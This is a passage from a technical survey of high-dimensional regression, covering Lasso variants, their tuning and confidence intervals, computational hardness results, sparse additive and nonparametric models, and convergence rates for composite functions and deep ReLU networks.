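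Fan and Li called this kind of result the oracle property: as n grows, the method does as well as if we knew which variables were relevant. The property is weaker than it sounds, because it holds for coefficients that stay fixed while n grows. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007) compares it to an old trick by the statistician Joseph Hodges, whose estimator is the average of n measurements, except that it returns zero whenever the average is below n^(−1/4) in absolute value. With n = 10,000 and noise variance 1, the cutoff is 0.1 and the average has a standard error of 0.01. If the true value is zero, the estimator is almost always exactly right. If it is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero, and its squared error is 25 times that of the plain average. This factor grows as √n when the true value stays at half the cutoff. SCAD, MCP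 and the adaptive Lasso have the same weakness, so they work well when the relevant coefficients are clearly larger than the noise.

### Choosing the penalty

The λ in the fast rate is proportional to σ, and σ is hard to estimate when d exceeds n, because a perfect fit leaves no residuals. The square-root Lasso, from Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, avoids the problem by minimising

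√((1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)²) + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

At the true θ, the derivative of the first term with respect to θⱼ is, up to sign, the average of xᵢⱼεᵢ divided by the root mean square of the noise. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so σ cancels and a single λ works for every noise level. The recommended λ is 1.1/√n times the 1 − 0.05/(2d) quantile of the standard normal distribution. In the previous section's example (n = 1,000, d = 10,000, s = 10), this is 0.159 for any σ. The objective remains convex, and the squared error has the same order as the Lasso's, σ² s log d/n, even for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

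SLOPE, which Małgorzata Bogdan and colleagues developed in the 2010s, addresses the gap between log d and log(d/s). It sorts the coefficients by absolute value and penalises the largest most heavily, with a weight on the j-th largest proportional to σ√(log(2d/j)/n). The tenth largest of d noise terms is smaller than the largest, so the tenth largest coefficient needs a smaller penalty to keep noise out. Bellec, Lecué and Tsybakov prove in *Slope meets Lasso* (2016) that SLOPE reaches the minimax rate σ² s log(d/s)/n without knowing s, under a condition slightly stronger than the restricted eigenvalue condition.

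They also show that the ordinary Lasso reaches this rate if λ is proportional to σ√(log(d/s)/n) instead of σ√(log d/n), so the extra logarithm came from the tuning and the proof, not from the ℓ1 norm. The smaller penalty lets through at most about s noise terms, which doesn't change the order of the error. If s is unknown, an estimate from the data can replace it.

The standard λ may also be too large when variables are correlated, because correlation makes the largest noise term smaller than the estimate based on log d. In *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, Liu (2026) identifies ranges of λ in which a simple refinement predicts better than the Lasso. The results favour choosing λ according to the largest noise term for the actual design matrix.

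### Grouped variables

Some variables make sense only together, such as the indicators for the categories of one survey question. The group Lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin proposed in 2006, replaces the ℓ1 penalty with λ Σ_g √m_g ‖θ_g‖, where θ_g contains the m_g coefficients of group g and ‖θ_g‖ is its Euclidean length. This length has a kink only where the whole group is zero, so the method keeps or drops entire groups.

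In 2011, Karim Lounici and colleagues showed that with k relevant groups out of G, each containing m variables, the group Lasso has an error of order σ²k(m + log G)/n under a grouped version of the restricted eigenvalue condition. The logarithm now counts once per relevant group instead of once per relevant variable. If the 10,000 variables form 1,000 groups of ten and the ten relevant ones fill a single group, k(m + log G) is 17, compared with 92 for s log d. But if the ten relevant variables are in ten different groups, k(m + log G) rises to 169, and the plain Lasso has the better bound.

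### Confidence intervals

The Lasso's estimates are biased and often exactly zero, so ordinary standard errors don't apply to them. In 2014 three groups of statisticians published versions of a correction that is now called the debiased Lasso. For the coefficient of variable j, it runs a second Lasso that predicts variable j from all the others and keeps the residuals zᵢ. The corrected estimate is

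θ̃ⱼ = θ̂ⱼ + Σᵢ zᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂·xᵢ) / Σᵢ zᵢxᵢⱼ.

Substituting yᵢ = θ·xᵢ + εᵢ, and writing Δ = θ̂ − θ as before, we get

θ̃ⱼ − θⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢεᵢ / Σᵢ zᵢxᵢⱼ − Σ_{k≠j} Δₖ (Σᵢ zᵢxᵢₖ / Σᵢ zᵢxᵢⱼ).

The first term is Gaussian with a standard deviation of order σ/√n, which is what we need to build a confidence interval. The second term is leftover bias. The second Lasso keeps each ratio in that term to order √(log d/n), and if the design is good, the absolute values of the Δₖ sum to order σs√(log d/n), so the bias is of order σs log d/n. This is negligible next to σ/√n only if s log d is much smaller than √n.

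This requirement is far stronger than the one for prediction. With d = 10,000 and s = 10, accurate prediction requires n well above 92, while confidence intervals require n well above 92², or about 8,500. The requirement is not just an artifact of the proof. *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) shows that, in tests of weighted sums of coefficients, the smallest detectable effect can include a term of order s log d/n on top of the usual 1/√n when the correlations between variables are unknown. If the variables are known to be uncorrelated, the extra term disappears (up to logarithms).

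Economists often care about one coefficient, the effect of a treatment, and include the other variables only as controls. The double Lasso, which Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen published in 2014, selects controls with two Lassos, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the treatment. It then uses least squares to regress the outcome on the treatment and every control that either Lasso selected.

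Suppose a control has a coefficient of 0.1 in the outcome equation and a correlation of 0.8 with the treatment, and all variables have variance 1. With n = 1,000, a Lasso for the outcome will usually omit the control, which biases the estimated treatment effect by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or two and a half standard errors. The Lasso for the treatment will select it. A control that both Lassos omit typically has two small coefficients, and the bias is their product. Many such controls can still add up to a large bias, a real problem in economic data.

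### Coefficients that decay

Exact zeros are often implausible. Approximate sparsity is the weaker assumption that a few coefficients are large and the rest are small. One way to make it precise is to require Σⱼ |θⱼ|^q ≤ R for some q between 0 and 1, where a smaller q means that the coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest in absolute value, decay faster.

A short calculation for an orthogonal design gives the rate. Let τ = σ√(log d/n), roughly the level below which a coefficient can't be distinguished from noise. At most R/τ^q coefficients can exceed τ, and estimating each adds about τ² to the squared error, for a total of Rτ^(2−q). Setting the others to zero adds the sum of their squares, which is also at most Rτ^(2−q). The squared error is therefore of order R(σ² log d/n)^(1−q/2). As q approaches 0 this becomes the fast rate, with R as the number of nonzero coefficients, and at q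 = 1 it is the slow rate. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu proved that no method can improve on this order in general.

Suppose θⱼ = 1/j², σ = 1 and d = 10,000. With 1,000 observations, τ is 0.096, so only the first three coefficients are worth estimating. The error from estimating them and the error from omitting the rest add up to 0.035. With 100,000 observations, ten coefficients are worth estimating and the total error is 0.0012. A hundred times the data cuts the error by a factor of about 30 rather than 100, because the number of coefficients worth estimating grows with the sample. Approximate sparsity is a much more believable assumption than s = 10, but the error falls more slowly under it as the sample grows.

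### Searching all subsets

Least squares over all subsets of s variables reaches the minimax rate for every design, so it is the natural benchmark for the Lasso. For a long time the search was practical only for a few dozen variables. In 2016 Dimitris Bertsimas, Angela King and Rahul Mazumder wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, in which each coefficient has a yes-or-no variable that marks whether it may be nonzero. Modern solvers can rule out most subsets without examining them, and solved problems with hundreds of variables in minutes. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, the best subset was sparser than the Lasso's choice and predicted better.

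Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Ryan Tibshirani replied in 2017 that those simulations had used unusually strong signals. In their own simulations, the true function explained 5% to 86% of the output's variance. Subset search predicted better than the Lasso when the signal was strong and worse when it was weak. A simple greedy search did about as well as an exact search. The best method overall was a version of the relaxed Lasso, which averages the Lasso's coefficients with least squares coefficients on the variables it selected.

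Thresholding shows why the Lasso does better than subset search when signals are weak. The cutoff must be low to keep weak signals, so some noise passes it too. With a cutoff of one standard deviation of the noise, hard thresholding leaves 80% of the noise variance in an irrelevant coefficient, because whatever passes the cutoff stays at full size. Soft thresholding shrinks what passes and leaves 15%. This shrinkage is useful when signals are weak, although it is a defect when they are strong, so subset search's optimal rate for every design is not a reason to prefer it on an ordinary noisy dataset.

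### Designs that defeat the Lasso

Subset search has a clear theoretical advantage over the Lasso when variables are strongly correlated. Suppose two variables with variance 1 are almost identical, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.01, and f is 100 times that difference. Then f has variance 1 and depends on only two variables, but their coefficients are 100 and −100. Including them lowers the squared error by 1 and adds 200λ to the penalty. The Lasso drops both variables once λ reaches 0.01, but λ must be about 0.27 to keep out the noise from 10,000 variables when n = 1,000.

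When the aim is to estimate the coefficients rather than to predict, the Lasso can fail even if the variables are uncorrelated. Pathak and Ma (2024), in *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, use an orthogonal design with d = n in which half the variables have a mean square of 1 and the other half only 1/√n. For a variable with mean square v, the Lasso's threshold is λ/(2v), but the noise in its least squares coefficient is σ/√(nv). A λ large enough to remove the noise from the first half sets real coefficients in the second half to zero, so no single λ suits both. They prove that the Lasso's worst-case error stays above a constant as n grows, even if someone who knows θ picks the best λ for each dataset. Soft-thresholding the least squares coefficients directly gives an error of the optimal order, log n/√n.

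The result is less damaging in practice than it looks, because least squares needs n ≥ d and most users of the Lasso rescale all variables to the same mean square, which removes the problem in this example.

Equal scaling is not always the right choice. In *Lasso with Latents*, Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2024) consider variables that are correlated because they share a few unobserved causes. Each variable is a combination of h latent variables plus a part of its own. They show that the Lasso works if we divide each variable by the standard deviation of its own part. In the example with the two near-copies, this standard deviation is about 0.007, so the coefficients become 0.7 and −0.7 instead of 100 and −100. The latent variables are unknown, but an efficient procedure finds a good enough scaling. The rescaled Lasso then predicts well from about (s² + h) log d observations, where the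 ordinary Lasso may need a number proportional to d.

### What efficient algorithms can and cannot do

An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014), in *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, proved the first gap between such algorithms and subset search. They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, a somewhat stronger form of P ≠ NP. For any small δ > 0, there are then designs on which every polynomial-time method that returns at most s nonzero coefficients has a worst-case error of at least a constant times

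σ² s^(1−δ) log d / (γ²n).

Here γ is a restricted eigenvalue constant, corresponding to κ² in the derivation of the fast rate, and it can be extremely small. The error of subset search doesn't depend on γ.

This lower bound applies only to algorithms that return at most s nonzero coefficients. The plain Lasso may return more, so its bound can grow only as 1/γ, which is below the lower bound for small γ. A theorem about sparse answers is therefore little evidence that good predictions are hard to compute. The same is true of *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (2021), which shows under popular conjectures that finding a sparse solution takes about as long in the worst case as trying every subset.

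Worst-case designs might also never occur in real data. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, address this by connecting regression to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding the grid point nearest to a given location is hard, and new encryption standards rely on this. Gupte and colleagues use a variant in which the unknown is a list of signs, each +1 or −1.

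The reduction encodes a choice of signs as a sparse vector. With 12 signs, for example, we can form three blocks of four and create one variable for each of the 16 possible patterns in a block. Choosing the signs then means choosing one variable from each block, so s = 3 and d = 48. Almost all rows of the resulting design are random Gaussian vectors with correlated entries. An algorithm that improved enough on the Lasso's dependence on the restricted eigenvalue would also beat a standard algorithm for the lattice problem. This result, too, covers only methods that return sparse coefficients.

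For methods that may return any coefficients, the evidence is weaker. Kelner and colleagues and, independently, Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, start from the problem of detecting whether d Gaussian variables are independent or some hidden combination of s + 1 of them has almost no variance, given n samples. In the second case, each variable in the combination is nearly a linear function of the other s, so a good sparse regression method would detect it. Detection in polynomial time seems to take about s² samples, so regression should as well. These instances can't yield a stronger bound, because the Lasso solves them with about s² log d samples.

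The evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for these problems comes largely from the low-degree method. Researchers prove that no low-degree polynomial in the data can distinguish a hidden signal from pure noise, and take this as a sign that no efficient algorithm can. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the general conjecture behind this inference, for algorithms with longer running times, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard version. Mao constructs random graphs that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from graphs whose edges are chosen by independent coin tosses, although a fast test based on the rank of a matrix can, even after some noise is added.

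Those graphs come from error-correcting codes and do not resemble a regression problem. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, also list many statistical problems in which the method has located the gap correctly. Buhai and colleagues support the s² bound with a second restricted model of computation. The bound remains a reasonable guess, but the general conjecture can no longer be used to support it.

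The table below summarizes what is known for Gaussian designs with arbitrary unknown correlations and a small constant prediction error. The last column omits constants, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

| | Observations | With s = 10, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subset search, in about d^s steps | s log(d/s) | 69 |
| Likely minimum for efficient algorithms | the smaller of s² and d | 100 |
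| Best known efficient algorithm (least squares) | d | 10,000 |

Nobody knows where the truth lies between the last two rows. Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025) point out in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* that there isn't even a widely accepted candidate for a hard instance for random designs.

Their theorem narrows down where to look for one. It allows almost any design but assumes that the s relevant variables are a random subset of the d. A polynomial-time algorithm then predicts well from a number of observations that grows as s⁴ log d. The algorithm changes the coordinates so that, apart from a small set of variables it can identify, the coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm, and then relies on the slow rate. In the running example s⁴ log d is 92,000, so plain least squares would need less data, and the theorem helps only when d is far larger than s⁴. But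 it implies that the problem is hard only if the design is bad and the relevant variables are also an unfavorable subset, as they are when f is the difference between two near-copies.

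## 2005–2012: Dropping linearity while keeping few relevant variables

The Lasso can miss a relevant variable, however large the sample, if the variable's effect isn't linear. The statistician Berwin Turlach gave an example with ten independent inputs, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the function (x₁ − 1/2)² + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. The first term is symmetric around x₁ = 1/2, so x₁ has no correlation with the output, and the best linear model gives it a coefficient of zero. Between 2005 and 2012, statisticians worked out what happens when f still depends on only s of the d variables but need not be linear.

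### Sparse additive models

An additive model replaces each term θⱼxⱼ of a linear model with an unknown smooth function fⱼ(xⱼ) of one variable. The idea goes back to Stone, who pointed out that such models avoid the poor accuracy of general high-dimensional regression, as *Statistical inference in sparse high-dimensional additive models* (2016) recounts. But fitting all d functions still takes many more observations than variables. A sparse additive model therefore assumes that only s of the functions are nonzero:

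f(x) = Σ_{j∈S} fⱼ(xⱼ), where S is an unknown set of s variables.

*Component selection and smoothing in multivariate nonparametric regression* (Yi Lin and Hao Helen Zhang, 2006) introduced this model and a method for fitting it, COSSO. *Sparse Additive Models* (Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues, 2007) introduced a simpler method, SpAM, which minimises half the mean squared error plus λ Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖, where ‖fⱼ‖ is the root mean square of fⱼ over the inputs. If fⱼ(xⱼ) = θⱼxⱼ and xⱼ has a mean square of 1, then ‖fⱼ‖ = |θⱼ|, so the Lasso is the special case in which every function is a straight line through the origin.

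SpAM cycles through the variables, updating one function at a time, until the estimates settle. For variable j, it subtracts the current estimates of all the other functions from the outputs and smooths what remains against xⱼ, for example by local averaging. This gives a curve Pⱼ with a root mean square of r. The new estimate of fⱼ is (1 − λ/r)Pⱼ if r is above λ and zero otherwise, which is soft thresholding applied to a whole function. With λ = 0.2, a curve with r = 0.5 shrinks to 60% of its height, and a curve with r = 0.15 becomes zero.

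SpAM is also a form of the group Lasso. If we write each fⱼ as a weighted sum of K fixed basis functions, such as waves of increasing frequency, the K weights for one variable form a group. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the design, SpAM selects exactly the right variables with probability approaching 1, even if d grows as fast as exp(n^ξ) for some ξ below 3/5.

With many basis functions, a penalty on size alone produces curves that are too wiggly. SpAM prevents this through the choice of smoother. Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2008), in *High-dimensional additive modeling*, instead put smoothness into the penalty, which for each function is

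λ₁ √(‖fⱼ‖² + λ₂ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx).

The integral is large when the slope of fⱼ changes a lot. For a fixed λ₂, this is again a group Lasso problem after a change of coordinates, so standard algorithms solve it. If a compatibility condition like the Lasso's holds, the squared error at the training inputs is of order s(log d/n)^(4/5) for functions with two derivatives. This rate is close to the best possible, but the error from learning the functions is multiplied by a power of log d.

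### The price of finding and the price of learning

Two groups removed this factor by penalising size and roughness separately. Koltchinskii and Yuan (2010), in *Sparsity in multiple kernel learning*, and Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, show that the prediction error is then at most of order

s log d/n + s n^(−2α/(2α+1)),

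where α is the smoothness of each fⱼ and the noise variance is 1. Raskutti and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this order, except that their lower bound has log(d/s) in place of log d.

The two terms follow from a short calculation with the group Lasso. Approximating a function of smoothness α with K basis functions leaves a squared error of about K^(−2α), or sK^(−2α) for all s functions if the inputs are independent. The group Lasso, with s relevant groups out of d and K coefficients in each, adds an error of order s(K + log d)/n. Increasing K lowers the first error and raises the second. The first error equals the sK/n part of the second when K = n^(1/(2α+1)), where both are s n^(−2α/(2α+1)). The remaining part, s log d/n, doesn't depend on K.

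The logarithmic term comes from finding the relevant variables, and it is the same as in the linear model. The other term comes from learning s one-variable functions, and it would remain even if we knew which variables to use. Because d appears only in the first term, irrelevant variables don't make the functions any harder to learn.

With n = 1,000, d = 10,000, s = 10 and α = 2, and ignoring constants, finding the variables contributes s log(d/s)/n = 0.069 to the error, and learning the functions contributes 10 × 1,000^(−4/5) = 0.040. Giving up linearity therefore adds only about 60% to the error from finding the variables. The two terms are equal at about 16,000 observations, and at 100,000 they are 0.0007 and 0.0010, so learning the functions contributes more. Yuan and Zhou (2015), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*, find the same two regimes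 for functions that are only approximately sparse. In one, the optimal rate equals that of linear regression, and in the other it equals that of estimating a single one-variable function.

The two proofs make different assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues require independent inputs, which real data rarely have. Koltchinskii and Yuan assume that the whole sum f stays within fixed bounds, however many functions it contains. Raskutti and colleagues show that this bound makes the problem easier once s is of order √n or more. For example, if α = 2 and s grows as n^(4/5), the worst-case error can fall roughly as n^(−1/5) with the bound, but no method can make it shrink to zero without the bound. *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs* (2026) still uses the rate as its benchmark for sparse additive estimation.

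### Any smooth function of a few variables

Additive models rule out interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. To allow interactions, we can let f be any smooth function of s unknown variables. The *Rodeo* algorithm (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2008) finds these variables while estimating f at a point x. It fits a linear function to the observations near x, with a separate bandwidth for each variable that sets how close observations must be in that direction.

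All bandwidths start large. At each step, the Rodeo computes how strongly the estimate at x responds to a small change in each bandwidth. If noise would not explain a response that large, the algorithm multiplies that bandwidth by a constant such as 0.8. Otherwise it stops changing that bandwidth. Irrelevant variables keep their wide bandwidths, so the method averages over them and loses few observations. In a test with ten variables and f = 5x₁²x₂², the bandwidths of x₁ and x₂ shrank and the other eight stayed large. On Turlach's example, a variant of the algorithm selected x₁ right after the four linear variables in 72 of 100 runs, compared with about 25% for a stepwise relative of the Lasso.

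For α = 2 and fixed s, the Rodeo's squared error at x falls almost as fast as n^(−4/(4+s)), the best possible rate when the relevant variables are known. But the theorem holds only if d grows no faster than log n/log log n, which is about 5 for a million observations (up to a constant). It also requires f to be curved at x along the axis of every relevant variable. A linear function has no such curvature, so Lafferty and Wasserman suggest running the Lasso first and applying the Rodeo to the residuals.

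Comminges and Dalalyan (2011) showed in *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection* that the restriction on d came from the method rather than the problem. They write f as a sum of waves in d dimensions. A variable is irrelevant exactly when every wave that varies along its axis has a coefficient of zero. Their procedure goes through all sets of at most s variables. For each variable in a set, it adds up the squared estimates of the low-frequency coefficients that involve it, subtracts what noise alone would contribute, and compares the result with a threshold. For fixed s, this finds the right variables whenever (log d)/n is below some constant, and no method succeeds when (log d)/n is above a larger constant. So d can grow exponentially with n, but no faster, as in linear regression.

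The two problems differ when s grows. The number of low-frequency waves increases exponentially with s, and each one adds noise. If each variable has only the frequencies −1, 0 and 1, there are 59,049 waves for s = 10 and 3.5 billion for s = 20. When d grows no faster than a power of n, Comminges and Dalalyan prove that selection is possible if s is below a constant times log n. They also prove that selection is impossible if s is above a larger constant times log n in an idealised version of regression, where one observes the whole function plus noise. They expect the same for ordinary regression. In a linear model, by contrast, s can be almost as large as n.

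Estimating f is harder still. Yang and Tokdar (2014), in *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions*, prove that the minimax rate is

n^(−2α/(2α+s)) + s log(d/s)/n.

The error term for finding the variables is the same as before, but the term for learning the function now has s in the exponent. If s grows as log n, this second term levels off at e^(−2α), so s has to grow more slowly than log n for the error to go to zero. Assuming few relevant variables therefore replaces the curse of dimensionality in d with one in s.

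The next table shows how many observations make the price of learning equal to 0.01, for α = 2 and ignoring constants.

| Relevant variables s | Sum of one-variable functions | Any smooth function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 5,600 | 10 million |
| 20 | 13,000 | 1 trillion |

These numbers concern only the amount of data. Like subset search in the linear model, the procedure of Comminges and Dalalyan may have to examine every set of s variables. It can stop early if smaller sets reveal the relevant variables, as they do for additive functions. Later work on neural networks that select their inputs also assumes few relevant variables but fits the network by gradient descent.

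### Functions that defeat both models

The product x₁x₂ is the simplest function that an additive model can miss. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, the average of x₁x₂ is zero for any fixed value of either variable. The best additive approximation is therefore zero everywhere, and more data does not help SpAM. *SelectPFN* (2026) lists this as a limitation of both COSSO and SpAM, although COSSO can avoid it by including two-variable components.

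How much an additive model misses depends on where the inputs are centred. If x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

x₁x₂ = 1/4 + (x₁ − 1/2)/2 + (x₂ − 1/2)/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2),

and only the last term is an interaction. The additive part accounts for six sevenths of the variance. In many applications, an additive model may therefore predict reasonably well even though the variables interact.

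A model with s = 2 has no trouble representing x₁x₂, and its price of learning falls as n^(−2/3) for α = 2. The Rodeo still fails to select the variables, because the product has no curvature along either axis. (With evenly spread inputs, its estimate at x remains unbiased, since the interaction averages out around x.)

Now suppose all 128 variables matter in pairs, with f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₁₂₇x₁₂₈ and, again, independent inputs that have mean zero. The best additive approximation is still zero. The other model needs s = 128, and its error falls as n^(−1/33), which is 0.66 for a million observations.

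Combining the two models solves this problem. *Statistical inference in compound functional models* (Dalalyan, Ingster and Tsybakov, 2012) studies sums of m unknown functions of at most t variables each, in the same idealised version of regression. The error from learning the functions is m n^(−2α/(2α+t)), and the error from having to find the groups of variables grows, as before, only logarithmically with d. With 64 pairs, α = 2 and a million observations, the error from learning the functions is 64 × 0.0001 = 0.0064, even though every variable matters. Yang and Tokdar obtain similar rates for ordinary regression.

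But the pairs must be combined by addition. Squaring the sum of the 64 products creates terms such as x₁x₂x₃x₄, so the groups need four variables, and there are 2,016 ways to choose two pairs. Cubing the sum requires groups of six variables, and there are 41,664 ways to choose three pairs. Taking the sine of the sum requires a group of all 128 variables, and the combined model's rate is again n^(−1/33).

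Selecting variables can give a slower rate than necessary, even when only three variables matter. *Nonparametric Regression via Tree-Guided Feature Aggregation* (2026) considers a function that depends on three variables only through their sum. A model that selects variables treats this as a three-variable function and achieves the rate n^(−4/7) for α = 2, whereas someone who knew about the sum could learn a one-variable function at the rate n^(−4/5). The paper's method exploits such sums when a known tree specifies which variables it may add together.

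The sine of the sum of the 64 products also has a short description. It takes 64 multiplications, 63 additions of two numbers and one sine, so it is a composition of 128 functions with at most two inputs each. In the notation of compositional sparsity, t = 2 even though s = 128.

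## 2007–2021: Convergence rates for composite functions and deep networks

Models that only select variables fail on the sine of a sum of 64 products, even though this function is composed of simple steps. Between 2007 and 2021, statisticians worked out how fast an estimator can learn such compositions. The rate depends on how smooth each constituent function is and how many inputs it takes. If the constituents are smooth enough, the total number of variables affects only the constants. Deep networks reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if they fit the training data almost as well as possible.

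### Nested sums of one-variable functions

Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, studied functions of the form F(m₁(x₁) + … + m_d(x_d)), where F and the mⱼ are unknown. They then replaced each xⱼ with another sum of unknown one-variable functions, and repeated this for any fixed number of levels. The same variable may appear in several places.

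The sine example has this form. Since uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4, each product is a difference of two squares, each a one-variable function of a sum. The function therefore needs one sine, 128 squares and 256 linear functions.

Horowitz and Mammen choose the functions that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on roughness. If all the functions have the same smoothness α, a whole number of at least 2, the prediction error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+1)), the same rate as for learning a single function of one variable. For α = 2 the rate is n^(−4/5), whereas the combined model from the previous section has a rate of only n^(−1/33) on the sine example.

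The proof counts candidate functions. To approximate every one-variable function of smoothness α to within δ, we need a list of candidates whose length has a logarithm of order δ^(−1/α). We make one such list for the inner sum and one for F. If the slope of F is at most C, replacing the inner sum with the nearest candidate changes the output by at most Cδ, and replacing F adds at most δ. Some pair of candidates therefore comes within (C + 1)δ of the true function, and the number of pairs still has a logarithm of order δ^(−1/α). We can use the data to select a good pair once nδ² exceeds this logarithm, which gives δ² of order n^(−2α/(2α+1)), the same rate as for a single one-variable function but with a different constant.

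The smoothness requirement is the main restriction here. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that nested sums of one-variable functions can represent every continuous function on a cube, so the form alone excludes no continuous function. But the one-variable functions in his construction are generally very rough. Horowitz and Mammen left open what happens when the functions differ in smoothness.

### Rough outer functions

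Juditsky, Lepski and Tsybakov (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation of composite functions*, compose only two functions but let their smoothness differ. They study f(G(x)), where G takes all d variables and has smoothness α₀, and f takes one variable and has smoothness α₁. They assume that one observes the whole function plus noise, and they measure the largest error at any point.

When α₀ and α₁ are both at most 1, the composition can be as rough as a function of smoothness α₀α₁. For example, the square root has smoothness 1/2, and applying it twice gives a function of smoothness 1/4. Knowing that the function is a composition doesn't improve the rate in this range. It also doesn't help when f is at least as smooth as G and α₁ is at least 1, because f could be the identity and G could be any function of smoothness α₀.

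The structure does help when α₀ is above 1 and also above α₁. Near any point, G is almost linear, so f(G(x)) changes mainly in one direction, the gradient of G. The estimator finds this direction from the data and averages over a box that is narrow along it and long in the others. With d = 10, α₀ = 2 and α₁ = 1, the squared error falls as n^(−4/15), up to logarithms, compared with n^(−1/6) for an arbitrary function of ten variables with smoothness 1. Halving the squared error takes about 13 times as much data, instead of 64 times. The improvement is limited because G still depends on all ten variables.

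Juditsky and colleagues study the largest error, which also affects the rate. In most regression problems, the largest and average errors have the same rate up to a logarithm. But for F(m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂)) with α = 2 throughout, their argument implies that the squared largest error can't fall faster than about n^(−8/11), while the average squared error of Horowitz and Mammen's estimator falls as n^(−4/5). The rates differ because a feature of F and m₂ confined to a small neighbourhood hardly affects the average, and only the few observations in that neighbourhood carry information about it. The results below are about the average squared error.

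### Constituents with several inputs

In 2017 Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak allowed constituent functions with up to t inputs. Kohler and Langer describe this model and its successors in *Discussion of "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*. At the lowest level, a function takes t weighted sums of the original variables as inputs. At each higher level, a function is a sum of terms that each take t functions from the level below as inputs. Kohler and Krzyżak fitted multilayer networks to such functions and proved the rate n^(−2α/(2α+t)), up to logarithmic factors, for α ≤ 1. Benedikt Bauer and Kohler extended the result to α > 1 in 2019, using networks with a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. Kohler and Langer think the model is plausible for complex technical systems, because engineers build these from modules that themselves consist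 of modules.

Schmidt-Hieber, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2020, let both the smoothness and the number of inputs vary from level to level, and used ReLU networks. His class consists of all functions

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

where g₀ acts first. Level i turns dᵢ numbers into dᵢ₊₁ numbers, starting from d₀ = d and ending with a single output. Each number that level i produces is a function of at most tᵢ of the dᵢ inputs and has smoothness αᵢ. A constant K bounds these functions and their derivatives. The estimator does not need to know which inputs each constituent takes. (Kohler and Langer go slightly further and let smoothness and inputs vary within a level.)

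The same function usually has many such representations. The rate below holds for each of them, so we can choose the one that gives the fastest rate. In the knockout tournament from the first section, each constituent is the maximum of two numbers, which has a kink, so α = 1 and t = 2. This would give the rate n^(−1/2). But max(u, v) can also be written as v + max(u − v, 0). The subtraction and addition are infinitely smooth, and the only function with a kink, max(x, 0), has a single input. So α = 1 and t = 1, which improves the rate to n^(−2/3).

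Similarly, a sum of 128 numbers has 128 inputs but is infinitely smooth, so we can choose its α as large as we like, and the sum never limits the convergence rate.

### Effective smoothness

The effect of an error in one constituent function on the final output depends on the smoothness of the functions applied after it. Suppose the estimate of a function at level i is off by δ. If the functions at the next level have smoothness 1 or more, their slopes are bounded, so the error grows by at most a constant factor. If their smoothness is αᵢ₊₁ < 1, the error can become as large as a constant times δ^(αᵢ₊₁). For example, the square root can turn an error of 0.0001 near zero into an error of 0.01. After all the later levels, the error is at most of order δ raised to the product of min(αₗ, 1) over all l > i.

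To approximate a function of tᵢ variables, we can divide its domain into N small cubes and use one polynomial on each. The cubes have sides of about N^(−1/tᵢ), so the error at level i is of order N^(−αᵢ/tᵢ). At the final output, this becomes N^(−αᵢ∗/tᵢ), where

αᵢ∗ = αᵢ × ∏_{l>i} min(αₗ, 1)

is the effective smoothness of level i. Estimating N polynomials from n noisy observations adds a squared error of order N/n. The two squared errors, N^(−2αᵢ∗/tᵢ) and N/n, are equal when N = n^(tᵢ/(2αᵢ∗+tᵢ)). Every level contributes an error of this kind, and the slowest one determines the rate:

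φ = maxᵢ n^(−2αᵢ∗/(2αᵢ∗+tᵢ)).

This formula covers the case that Horowitz and Mammen left open. Suppose the mⱼ in F(m₁(x₁) + … + m_d(x_d)) have smoothness 2 and F has smoothness 1/2. The effective smoothness of the mⱼ is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which gives the rate n^(−2/3). F gives the slower rate n^(−1/2), so the outer function determines the overall rate.

### Networks that multiply

The calculation above uses polynomials, but a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions. Schmidt-Hieber's proof therefore begins by showing that a small deep network can multiply two numbers almost exactly. The proof builds on constructions by Matus Telgarsky and Dmitry Yarotsky.

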